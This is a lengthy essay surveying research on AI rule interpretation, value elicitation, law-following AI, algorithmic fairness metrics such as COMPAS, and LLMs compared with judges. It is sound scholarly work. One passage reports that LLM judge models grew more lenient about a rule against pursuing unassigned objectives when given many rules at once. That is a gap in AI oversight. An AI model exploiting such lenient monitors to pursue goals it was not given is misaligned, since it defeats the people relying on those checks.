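Agreement among interpreters doesn't make a rule good. "Remove every post that contains this word" would give them almost nothing to disagree about, and it would ban the minority's members every time. He and colleagues accept that their reworded rules may not match what the rule's author intended. They also left the rules unchanged and told all five models how to read them, for instance narrowly by their words or broadly by their purpose. This generally reduced disagreement, which was at or near its highest when the models got no such instruction. But someone has to choose how the models should read the rules, and that choice may decide the case of the reclaimed slur.

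Those five models are well behind the current frontier. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) used newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. Six models judged 500 conversations against 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec, once with each rule alone and once with all the rules together. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and were nearly always more lenient when the model saw all the rules together. In one conversation, an assistant told a user that melatonin was generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule about regulated advice, but none when it saw the full set.

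Many of the largest shifts concerned style, such as being concise or warm. More worryingly, all six models were less likely to find a breach of a rule against pursuing objectives a model was not given.

Liao and colleagues also report how often a model's verdict on a whole set of rules contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules, where breaking any one rule counts as breaching the set. The rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this rise is expected because errors accumulate across rules. A judge that wrongly finds a breach of each rule 1% of the time will find at least one breach among 57 rules in about 44% of harmless conversations. But such random errors wouldn't make verdicts on individual rules so consistently more lenient.

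Leniency can be justified. Lawyers also read a provision in light of the ones around it, and a moderator given both the ban on slurs and a rule protecting free expression might have good reason to allow the reclaimed word. But courts do this openly, whereas these models' readings shift without anyone having decided that they should. Making the models go through the rules one by one didn't reliably fix this, since it reduced the inconsistency for three of them and increased it for two.

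### What a thick model adds

Edelman and colleagues think ratings and free text share the weakness of accepting anything as a value. For example, when members of the public helped write a constitution for an AI, one of the resulting principles was that the AI should be fun. Edelman and colleagues instead propose a family of approaches they call thick models of value. These specify a structure that something must have to count as a value or norm, much as a grammar constrains sentences, without specifying which values people should hold.

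A preference records only that someone ranks A above B. A thick model of values also represents what the person cares about in A and whether they care about it for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also connect the value to the social practice that gives it meaning and describe what would make another value an improvement on it.

A concrete example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues in which an LLM interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants started with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" but on reflection said they would pay attention to things like whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one such value to another in that situation would have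 become wiser. Their judgments form a graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values that the group as a whole regards as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen. That figure is high given the topic, and it is evidence that participants saw the process as legitimate.

In the moderator's case, the interviews might replace "remove it" and "leave it up" with two considerations: whether the word demeans anyone here, and whether people can choose what to call themselves. Participants might judge that a moderator who considers both is wiser than one who considers only the first. The moderator would then have a reason to leave the post up, and could give that reason to a user who had reported it.

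It would still have to work out whether the speaker belongs to the minority. The values in the graph are also short pieces of text, and the method does not cover how to use them to write or select responses. A person or AI using them for that has the same problem of interpretation as He and colleagues' five models.

How values are screened is also open to dispute. The method filters out slogans such as "Family Values", but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that a slogan can be shorthand for a complex position, so whoever designs the filter has considerable influence over which values are kept. When the question concerns a minority reclaiming a word, most participants won't belong to that minority and may not know what reclaiming the word means to its members. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

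### What the affected parties could agree to

Edelman and colleagues suggest contractualist reasoning for the moderator. Contractualism is a family of moral theories in which a rule is justified if the people who live under it could agree to it or, in another version, if nobody could reasonably reject it. They point to a computational version, resource-rational contractualism, which approximates such an agreement with limited time and computing power.

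The system starts from a list of the parties, what each stands to gain or lose, and some candidate rules. It can simulate a negotiation between the parties (virtual bargaining), and it can work out what would happen if everyone reasoned the same way (universalization). It then produces a rule that it predicts the parties would accept.

Suppose the candidates are a total ban on the slur, no ban, and a ban with an exception for members of the minority who use the word among themselves. Members who have reclaimed the word can object to the total ban, because it silences them in conversations where nobody is under attack. People who receive the slur as abuse can object to having no ban. The exception answers both objections, but universalizing it shows that claiming to be a member can't be enough to qualify, because abusers would make the same claim. The moderator would need better evidence,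 such as how the other people in the conversation respond.

The obvious weakness of a simulated agreement is that nobody has agreed to it. The system supplies the parties' objections from what it learned about them in training, which may not be much for a small community. Some older members of the minority may hate the word no matter who says it. If the simulation omits them, it will find an agreement that ignores their interests, just as Hadfield and Weingast's elite could ignore the peasant. The outcome also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the total ban stays in place by default, those who want an exception bargain from a weak position. Contractualism based on reasonable rejection is less exposed to this problem than contractualism based on mutual self-interest, but it relies on the system's idea of what is reasonable.

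### Law as the source of content

None of these methods gives the moderator's standard public authority, which is law's main advantage. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to act illegally, even when ordered to by the person or body they work for. The law would impose a broad set of duties directly on the agents, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They regard this as most urgent in government, where immunity rules often protect officials from liability afterwards.

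Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think capable agents will be able to read statutes and cases themselves, follow changes in the law, and consult a lawyer about hard questions. This looks plausible for a single provision, but a legal code can contain thousands, and Liao and colleagues found that models became less consistent as the number of rules rose from two to 57.

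Kolt and colleagues survey a wider field that they call legal alignment. It draws on the content of legal rules, lawyers' methods of interpretation, and legal structures such as the law of agency, which governs when an agent must ask its principal for clarification. In one version, an AI system follows the rules that would bind a human doing the same thing, whether or not those rules legally bind software.

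O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue for the proposal by citing four advantages of law over moral principles as a source of constraints. Democratic enactment makes law more legitimate, it comes from a small set of recognised sources, its prohibitions are usually clearer, and it has procedures for settling disputes about what it means. Citizens can vote for legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries, but they have little say in what goes into a company's constitution.

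Procedures for settling disputes may matter more than clear wording, since "racist language" would be no easier to interpret in a statute than in a platform's rules. A court would decide one case about a reclaimed slur and give reasons, and later courts would be expected to follow that decision or explain why they didn't. Models can use legal methods of interpretation, as they did in He and colleagues' work, but this only narrowed their disagreements, and they had no court to settle the rest.

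An objection in the online discussion of an earlier version, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, is that law adds nothing, because an AI system that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances. The reply there is that most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that simply pursue their objectives. The reply seems right, at least for now. The objection assumes that the system has learned people's preferences correctly, which is much harder for outsiders to check than whether its conduct complies with a statute.

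The first objection to relying on law is that it has gaps. In the United States, for example, the First Amendment restricts what the government can do about speech, but a private platform can generally remove the reclaimed word or keep it. A moderator that followed the law perfectly would still need another basis for choosing. Kolt and colleagues accept this and describe legal alignment as a lower bound on safe and ethical behaviour, not a complete account of it.

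Several countries' laws may apply at once. The speaker may live in one country and the reader in another, with the platform's servers in a third. Kolt and colleagues list these and other possible connections, and add that it is unclear who should choose among them. If the moderator applied the strictest country's law everywhere, it would silence people whose own law permits the word. Following the speaker's law could deny readers the protection their own law gives them.

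Unjust laws are a harder problem. A government might, for example, ban a minority's chosen name for itself and order platforms to remove it. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about laws that merely entrench inequality, and they warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law.

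*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes limiting that discretion by having all AI systems respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference, starting with those that have the widest support, such as the right to life and the protection of property. An adjudication system would rule authoritatively on whether any behaviour was permitted, and AI systems would learn to predict its rulings. This would give a system some basis for refusing a murderous order that was lawful under domestic law. It would help less with reclaimed slurs, where one person's freedom of expression may conflict with another's protection from abuse and there is no comparable consensus.

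An AI system may also obey the law too strictly. Legislators write many laws expecting only partial enforcement, and people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. The workshop proceedings conclude that a law-following system probably shouldn't obey perfectly, at least for many laws. Designers then have to decide how much disobedience to build in, and it is odd for a private company to make that decision about public law.

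### Keeping up with changing norms

Ratings and constitutions reflect the norms at the time they were written or last revised, but norms about slurs change. A word can go from insult to self-description within a generation, and a group can also give up a word it once reclaimed. A moderator that relies on fixed ratings or a fixed constitution will go on enforcing the old norm. An agent that learned from current sanctions might notice the change without anyone revising either, but a banned user would then have no written rule to cite.

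The best defence of written principles is that people can inspect and amend them. A platform that realises its mistake can add an exception for reclaimed uses, date it and publish it. With a reward model, it would need to collect new ratings, and users couldn't tell from the new scores what had changed. Kolt and colleagues make a stronger claim for law, arguing that the target updates itself as legislatures amend statutes and courts reinterpret them. They admit that law tends to lag behind technology.

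Changing the text doesn't by itself change the system, however. If the moderator reads its rules each time it makes a decision, the amendment can take effect at once. If its developers trained the rules into it, they have to train it again, which takes longer and costs more. Inspection works only if the published text is the one in use. Kolt and colleagues want outside researchers to have a right to see the specifications and standing instructions that companies actually use.

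Liao and colleagues' results suggest that how strictly a model applies a rule depends partly on the rules around it. Adding an exception for reclaimed slurs might also make the moderator more lenient about threats, and nobody could tell this by reading the amendment. A platform that adds the exception should therefore rerun the moderator on a large sample of past cases, including many unrelated to slurs, and review every verdict that changes.

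## Fairness as a formula and fairness as a judgment

A platform that reviews its moderator's verdicts will want to know whether the mistakes fall more heavily on some users than on others. It could compare how often the moderator wrongly removes the minority's posts with how often it wrongly removes everyone else's. Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness of this kind, mostly in debates about programs that estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The best-known definitions conflict, so somebody has to choose between them, and a court also has to consider things that none of them measures.

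### Counting errors by group

Suppose a program scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 0 to 1. Officials commonly turn such scores into decisions by setting a threshold, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes for detention before trial. Everyone above the threshold counts as high-risk.

The scores are calibrated if they match actual reoffending rates, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 reoffend. Calibration within groups requires this to hold for each group separately. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who were labeled high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who were not.

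The FPR and 1 − PPV are easy to confuse because both count harmless people who got the label. The FPR divides that count by the number of harmless people, while 1 − PPV divides it by the number of people who got the label. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate in a way that describes 1 − PPV. The difference between the two rates was central to the COMPAS dispute, described below.

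### Why the rates can't all match

Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who reoffend. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them. A PPV of 0.6 means four wrong labels for every six right ones. In general, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for each right one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong labels, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

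FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to show that fairness criteria conflict. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the program never labels a harmless person high-risk. Here are two groups of 100 people with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each:

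| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 25 |
| Reoffend and have the label | 30 | 15 |
| Don't reoffend | 50 | 75 |
| Don't reoffend but have the label | 20 | 10 |
| PPV | 30/50 = 60% | 15/25 = 60% |
| FNR | 20/50 = 40% | 10/25 = 40% |
| FPR | 20/50 = 40% | 10/75 = 13.3% |

A harmless person in group A is three times as likely to get the label as a harmless person in group B. This can happen even if the program has no information about anyone's group.

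The court could accept this difference or replace it with a difference in another measure. Lowering group A's FPR to 13.3% while keeping PPV at 0.6 would raise the group's FNR to 80%, missing 40 of the 50 people who reoffend. The court could instead let PPV differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best choice in some cases. With an FNR of 40% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, the label would be right 75% of the time in group A but only 50% in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same label differently depending on their group.

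*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold. Its three conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people who reoffend (x), and the same average score in both groups among people who don't (y). Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). In the example, y has to equal 1 − x for group A and (1 − x)/3 for group B. Both can hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can be met only if the groups have equal base rates.

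Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximately meeting all three fairness conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Human officials who estimate risk face the same conflict, because it doesn't depend on who or what produces the scores.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that many US states and localities used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The score was based on a questionnaire that covered matters such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind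 COMPAS, replied that PPV, the share of defendants labelled high-risk who reoffended, was the same for both groups. Other researchers replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

The two sides were mostly measuring different things. Chouldechova reanalysed 6,150 of the defendants and confirmed the gap in error rates, but also found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and that its positive predictive value (the share of defendants flagged as high-risk who reoffended) was about equal for both groups at the thresholds in dispute. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was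 wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

Among people who didn't reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a high-risk label that white defendants had. The ratio fell to 1.72 after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and seriousness of the charge, so differences in these factors explained only part of the gap.

All of these figures count rearrests, because nobody has a record of every offence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 50 people in each group in the table reoffended, but police caught all of them in group A and only half in group B. The records would then show the base rates in the table, and a program calibrated to those records would underestimate group B's risk.

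Records can also lack information needed for a comparison. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested the fairness of LLMs on Chinese cases, had to add details about judges and victims because written judgments mostly leave them out.

### Which errors matter

How much an unequal FPR matters depends on what the label leads to. If the label adds a year to a sentence, the harmless people in group A serve 4.8 extra months on average and those in group B serve 1.6. If it gets people help with housing or addiction, group A may be better off. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues that the conflict looks inescapable because researchers analyse one decision in isolation. A county that detained very few people before trial would still have unequal error rates, but they would matter much less.

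Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to over 15 times as much as a false alarm. Criminal trials treat the opposite error, convicting an innocent person, as worse, which is why the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Whether bail should follow the cost estimates or the trial standard is a moral and legal choice. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) similarly argues that unequal calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others, so an example from one setting can't settle whether it is unfair in another.

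The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks the conflict matters less than it seems, because most of these criteria aren't requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines that everyone carries a coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it. A program reads the number and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. No program could predict more accurately, and it is hard to see how this one could be unfair to anybody.

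Yet its error rates can differ between two rooms of people. In a simplified version, half the coins in room A have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, while in room B the chances are 60% and 40%. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, but the false positive rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Hedden's own version violates all of the eleven criteria he considers except calibration. He accepts that unequal error rates may still be evidence of unfairness.

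The comparison with coins has limits, because a coin's chance of heads is a fact about that coin, whereas a defendant's score comes from the records of other people who gave similar answers. *People are not coins* (2022) argues that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

Even calibration doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to, though people often defend it on those grounds. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that everybody belongs to many groups, and calibration for one pair of groups doesn't ensure it for another. Chouldechova mentions a real example, a risk score for people under federal supervision that early studies found calibrated by race but not by gender.

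### What a court still has to decide

The disparate impact doctrine in US employment law starts from statistics like these. Under it, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) notes that people often justify statistical fairness criteria by appealing to this doctrine.

A hiring program that accepts 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants fails a test of equal selection rates. In court, however, that difference only shifts the burden to the employer, which must show that the program selects for something the job requires. If it does, the applicants can still win by proving that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have worked as well and excluded fewer Black applicants. Two employers with identical numbers can therefore get opposite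 judgments if only one can justify its program.

The employer's reasons matter too. If it chose the program to keep Black applicants out, that is intentional discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment. Showing that the program predicts job performance well would not be a defense.

People may also have complaints that don't depend on how anyone else fared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that US constitutional law mostly handles these non-comparative complaints under the due process clause and comparative ones under the equal protection clause. In the risk example, 50 people in group A have the high-risk label and 20 of them won't reoffend, but the rates don't show which 20. A defendant who has found steady work since answering the questionnaire needs a chance to present that evidence, which equal error rates wouldn't give him.

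A fairness formula is also a poor guide to remedies. The court could equalise the FPRs in the example at 40% by giving the label to 20 more harmless people in group B, but this would help nobody. A judge who found discrimination would want to help the people it had harmed, perhaps by ordering new bail hearings or, in the hiring case, back pay.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

A prediction about reoffending can at least be checked against a later event, but whether a skirt breaks a dress code is a matter of judgment from the start. One seemingly sensible way to train a model for such judgments is to ask people about the facts, such as whether the skirt is short, and then apply the rule automatically. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly whether someone broke the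 rule.

The researchers wrote four codes, covering clothing in an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code. Twenty people who hadn't seen the code said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if that person found any of the three. Another 20 people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and picked the features that justified their answer.

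Logically, the two methods should agree, but people were less willing to find a violation than to report the features that made up one. When the question was about the rule, the average share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The two methods gave significantly different results for 63% of the meals that people disagreed about. Missing context might have caused some of the gap, so the researchers told another set of labellers the purpose of the features, for example that the clothes should suit an office or school. A significant difference remained in all four settings.

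Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong finding of violation could harm someone, while a wrong factual label only misdescribes a picture. If so, people weigh false positives more heavily when they judge violations, and factual labels don't capture that. Models trained on the factual labels found more violations than human judges did in all four settings. The loss of accuracy was comparable to the loss from adding 20–40% noise to the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data.

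The experiment shows that a developer can make a system harsher without meaning to, just by asking labellers a different question. It doesn't show that the lenient answers were right. The participants were crowd workers judging made-up rules with nothing at stake. If a school limits sugar to protect diabetic pupils, wrongly approving a meal might be a more serious mistake than wrongly rejecting one.

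The models were also small image and text classifiers that learned from labels alone, whereas an LLM can read the rule and consider its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which, when judging violations, at least some LLMs responded to a rule's text and purpose much as people did. This makes it less likely that current LLMs have the same problem in the same form, but the experiments didn't compare factual questions with questions about violations.

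### How language models judge fairness

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of LLMs. It put two related questions to six models: who is likely to get something, and who should get it. The questions covered 697 pairs of candidates with identical qualifications who differed in characteristics such as race, gender, class or age. A model might reasonably predict discrimination while refusing to discriminate itself. The study measured this gap as the rate at which a model treated the candidates equally when deciding, minus the rate at which it did so when predicting.

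Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at +0.55. GPT-5.5 scored lowest, at −0.14, because it rarely distinguished between the candidates, even in its predictions. These scores depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In a simplified prompt, removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" shifted a model's average by as much as 0.46.

In the hiring and housing cases, the models were told to answer the "should" question by selecting one candidate. All six favoured whichever candidate came first in the prompt. When the hiring results were averaged over both orders, all six also leaned towards the marginalised candidate. If an employer listed applicants in random order, comparing selection rates by race wouldn't reveal the preference for the candidate listed first, but an applicant who lost because she was listed second would still have a good complaint.

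Bhargava and colleagues aim for equal treatment, following the US doctrine of disparate treatment, but acknowledge that under some theories of fairness, a tie should go to the marginalised candidate.

People sometimes fail to separate whether a prediction is accurate from whether they approve of it. In a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues, participants read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that Person X thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. Most participants (93%) thought the two were equally likely to be doctors. They rated X poorly for accuracy and intelligence as well as for fairness. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave the same scenario to Claude and GPT-4o, which also condemned X. But X could be statistically right if most doctors are men, so a model can agree with people about fairness here while rejecting a sound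 prediction.

Other experiments are only about how to share things, without protected groups. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with 150 people who each imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. Each person answered ten questions about whether their share was acceptable or whether they would swap it. In one example, the share was worth $73 out of $236, which is more than a quarter of the total, but another pirate's share might still be worth more.

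The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time. This is low for a choice between two answers, but people also disagreed with each other, so even always giving the majority's answer would have missed some. Larger models did no better. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with people 61% of the time, and the much smaller Phi-4 67%. The models were also stricter than people. The models' approval fell sharply when an allocation no longer guaranteed either that nobody would prefer another person's share or that everyone got at least a quarter of the value, as they themselves valued it. When Han and colleagues trained two models on the human answers, the models mostly learned to give the most common answer.

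*Outraged AI* (2025) found similar strictness in experiments where punishing an unfair split came at a cost. People punished more as splits became more unequal, while LLMs already punished at a high rate when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and the rate hardly rose beyond that.

However, LLMs aren't always stricter than people about inequality. In one case in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), people's most common choice, at 32.6%, was the only perfectly equitable allocation. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 tries, and the other models never did. Across the cases, the models put economic efficiency first. An agency therefore has to test a model on the kind of decision it will make, rather than assume the model is generally too strict and apply a single correction.

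### Whose sense of fairness

The agency also has to decide whose judgments to use as the standard. *Whose Norms?* (2026) collected 4,098 judgments from 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US about situations in which a personal preference conflicts with a cultural norm, and tested LLMs on the same kind of conflict. The models' verdict was "allow" in 0.8% to 34.2% of cases, depending on the model family, and in 2.7% to 35.2%, depending on the country. The effect size for model family was about three times that for country (0.354 against 0.121). Switching to another company's model might therefore change an agency's verdicts more than moving to another country would.

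Several studies suggest that LLMs fit some cultures better than others, though the evidence is weaker. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that older models' moral scores matched people's most closely in English and less closely in Arabic and Japanese. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models understated the differences between countries and rated most topics as more acceptable than people did in international surveys, but it included models as old as GPT-2. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports an individualist bias in more recent models' advice, but it used only ten prompts, and the LLMs that scored the advice may share that bias.

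An agency could learn how people in the community it serves would apply its rules by asking them whether past cases broke those rules, using the same wording as its officials. General surveys of moral attitudes don't provide this information. The agency would need many answers for each case, because a single answer wouldn't show whether people disagree. Where people split almost evenly, neither verdict should count as the model's mistake, and an official should decide the case.

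## Applying law to cases: models compared with judges

A court must decide cases on which reasonable people would disagree, and the judge's ruling binds the parties even if another judge would have ruled the other way. To see how LLMs would decide such cases, researchers have given them cases that legal scholars had already tested on real judges.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) studied what drives judges' decisions by having US federal judges spend 55 minutes on an appeal adapted from a real case at an international war-crimes tribunal. The briefs were fictitious and concerned one easily understood issue of law. Each judge received one of four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, for reasons with no legal bearing on the appeal, and the precedent either supported the lower court's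 decision or went against it. With this 2 × 2 factorial design, the researchers could measure the effects of sympathy and precedent separately.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy and not detectably on the law, while the students' decisions depended on the law and not on sympathy. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than sympathy, which was true only of the students. The two groups also consulted the documents in different patterns and wrote different kinds of reasons.

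Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as the students had. In a blog post, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they describe trying to make it decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The first version of *Judge AI* reported "little success" with such prompts, and the revised version reports none.

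The evidence about human judges is limited, partly because the experiment was small. It divided 31 judges among four versions, about eight per version, and tested the effect of precedent by comparing about 15 judges with 16 others. With groups that small, only a difference of roughly 35 percentage points or more would be statistically significant, so precedent could have influenced quite a few judges without the experiment detecting it. Spamann and Kloehn also describe the precedent as weak, and a judge who gives a weak precedent little weight isn't necessarily ignoring the law.

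### Kansas or Nebraska

A second experiment used a duller case with a clearer legal answer. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges to decide a lawsuit over a car accident that happened in one state and involved people who lived in another. The judges had to choose whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The choice affected how much the injured person could recover, because of a cap on damages.

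Some of the judges were told they sat in Wyoming, which follows *lex loci delicti*, an old rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others were told they sat in South Dakota, where a court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. That test is a standard, which leaves more to the judge than a rule that names the deciding fact. The court has to weigh several connections, including where the parties live.

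The judges' decisions were hard to predict. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. In an earlier draft, they noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. Judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to apply the old place-of-accident rule instead. Sympathy had no detectable effect in this study, which weakens the claim that sympathy generally sways judges.

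Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. They kept Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as any departure from the law, so a decision was correct if it applied the law of the state that Wyoming's rule or South Dakota's standard pointed to. GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro were correct every time, though some other models weren't.

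Reports of the paper put the judges' score at 52%, but this is hard to reconcile with one summary of the original experiment, which says that judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than 50% under South Dakota's standard. If the two groups were about the same size, an overall rate of 52% would put South Dakota's at about 27%. A gap of 50 points among 61 judges would be highly significant, yet *Silicon Formalism* describes the gap between rule and standard as not significant. The judges seem to have departed from the law often, but the exact rate is uncertain because the figures probably come from different ways of counting.

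Posner and Saran also concede that a departure may not be lawless. A judge in South Dakota may be using the discretion that the standard allows. Wyoming's rule is the fairer test, and there the model has a real advantage, since it identified from the file where the accident happened and applied that state's law. But judges don't usually have to decide a case with only 50 minutes and a packet of documents. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, told her co-author in Norton and Rapoport that before ruling she reads the briefs, does her own research and discusses the issues with her law clerks, and that hearing the arguments has often changed her mind. Both experiments had also been in print for years, so the models' training data might have included them.

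### Why agreement with judges is a poor yardstick

How often a model agrees with judges means little when the judges disagree with each other. Suppose 70 of 100 judges would uphold a decision and 30 would reverse it. Two judges picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always upholds the decision agrees with a randomly picked judge 70% of the time. The model would score higher than the judges even if the 30 had the better argument. If the judges split evenly, any model would agree with a randomly picked judge 50% of the time on average, even if it chose by coin toss.

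A model can also score highly by copying judges' faults. In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o could have matched the judges only by letting a defendant's irrelevant traits affect the outcome. Posner has run into the same difficulty with exam marking. A disagreement between human and machine doesn't show which of them made the mistake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*

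Comparing both models and judges with the law avoids this problem, but only where the law gives a clear answer. For other cases, the factorial experiments are more useful than an agreement score because they test whether changing one feature of a case changes the decision. People can then argue about whether that feature should have mattered without first agreeing on who should have won.

### Law or justice, but not both

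Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tests equity, which means softening a rule because applying it strictly would be unjust in the case at hand. A war criminal's pleasant character, for example, doesn't make it unjust to apply a precedent strictly. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) comes closer to testing equity. It reports six experiments with short case descriptions, covering about 50,000 decisions, that compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newer models, date from 2025.

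In Katz and Zamir's study, people balanced the legal rule against what seemed just, but the models mostly did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their stated reasoning, and when told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

Suppose a lease lets a landlord evict any tenant who pays late, and a tenant who has paid on time for ten years pays a day late because she was in hospital. A judge with some discretion might refuse to evict her but still give the lease weight, and might well evict a tenant who was three months late, even one with a sympathetic reason. A system that decides by law alone would evict both tenants, and one that decides by justice alone might give the lease no weight. Equity depends on how far the rule should give way, so a system that can only choose between law and justice can't represent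 it.

Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. This conflicts slightly with Posner and Saran's results, since they could not make GPT-4o any less formalist. It also counts against a claim in their blog post, which Claude wrote and they lightly edited, that the model's formalism is deeply embedded in its architecture. A model that abandons the rules when told to do justice isn't formalist because of its architecture. More likely, these models treat an instruction to decide on one basis as an instruction to ignore all others. If so, a court that wanted equity from a model would have to tell it when, and how much, to depart from the rule, which judges have rarely had to write down.

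Requiring reasons and supplying precedents, two other techniques that affected people, had little effect on the models. An institution that asks a model to explain itself may therefore not make it more careful.

The models' decisions also varied much less than people's, partly because people have different backgrounds, while all the GPT-4o runs came from one model. The difference still matters in practice, because litigants who draw different judges may get different results on the same facts, and using a single model could reduce that. Katz and Zamir think consistency is generally good but also discuss its drawbacks. An obvious drawback is that a consistent model repeats its mistakes.

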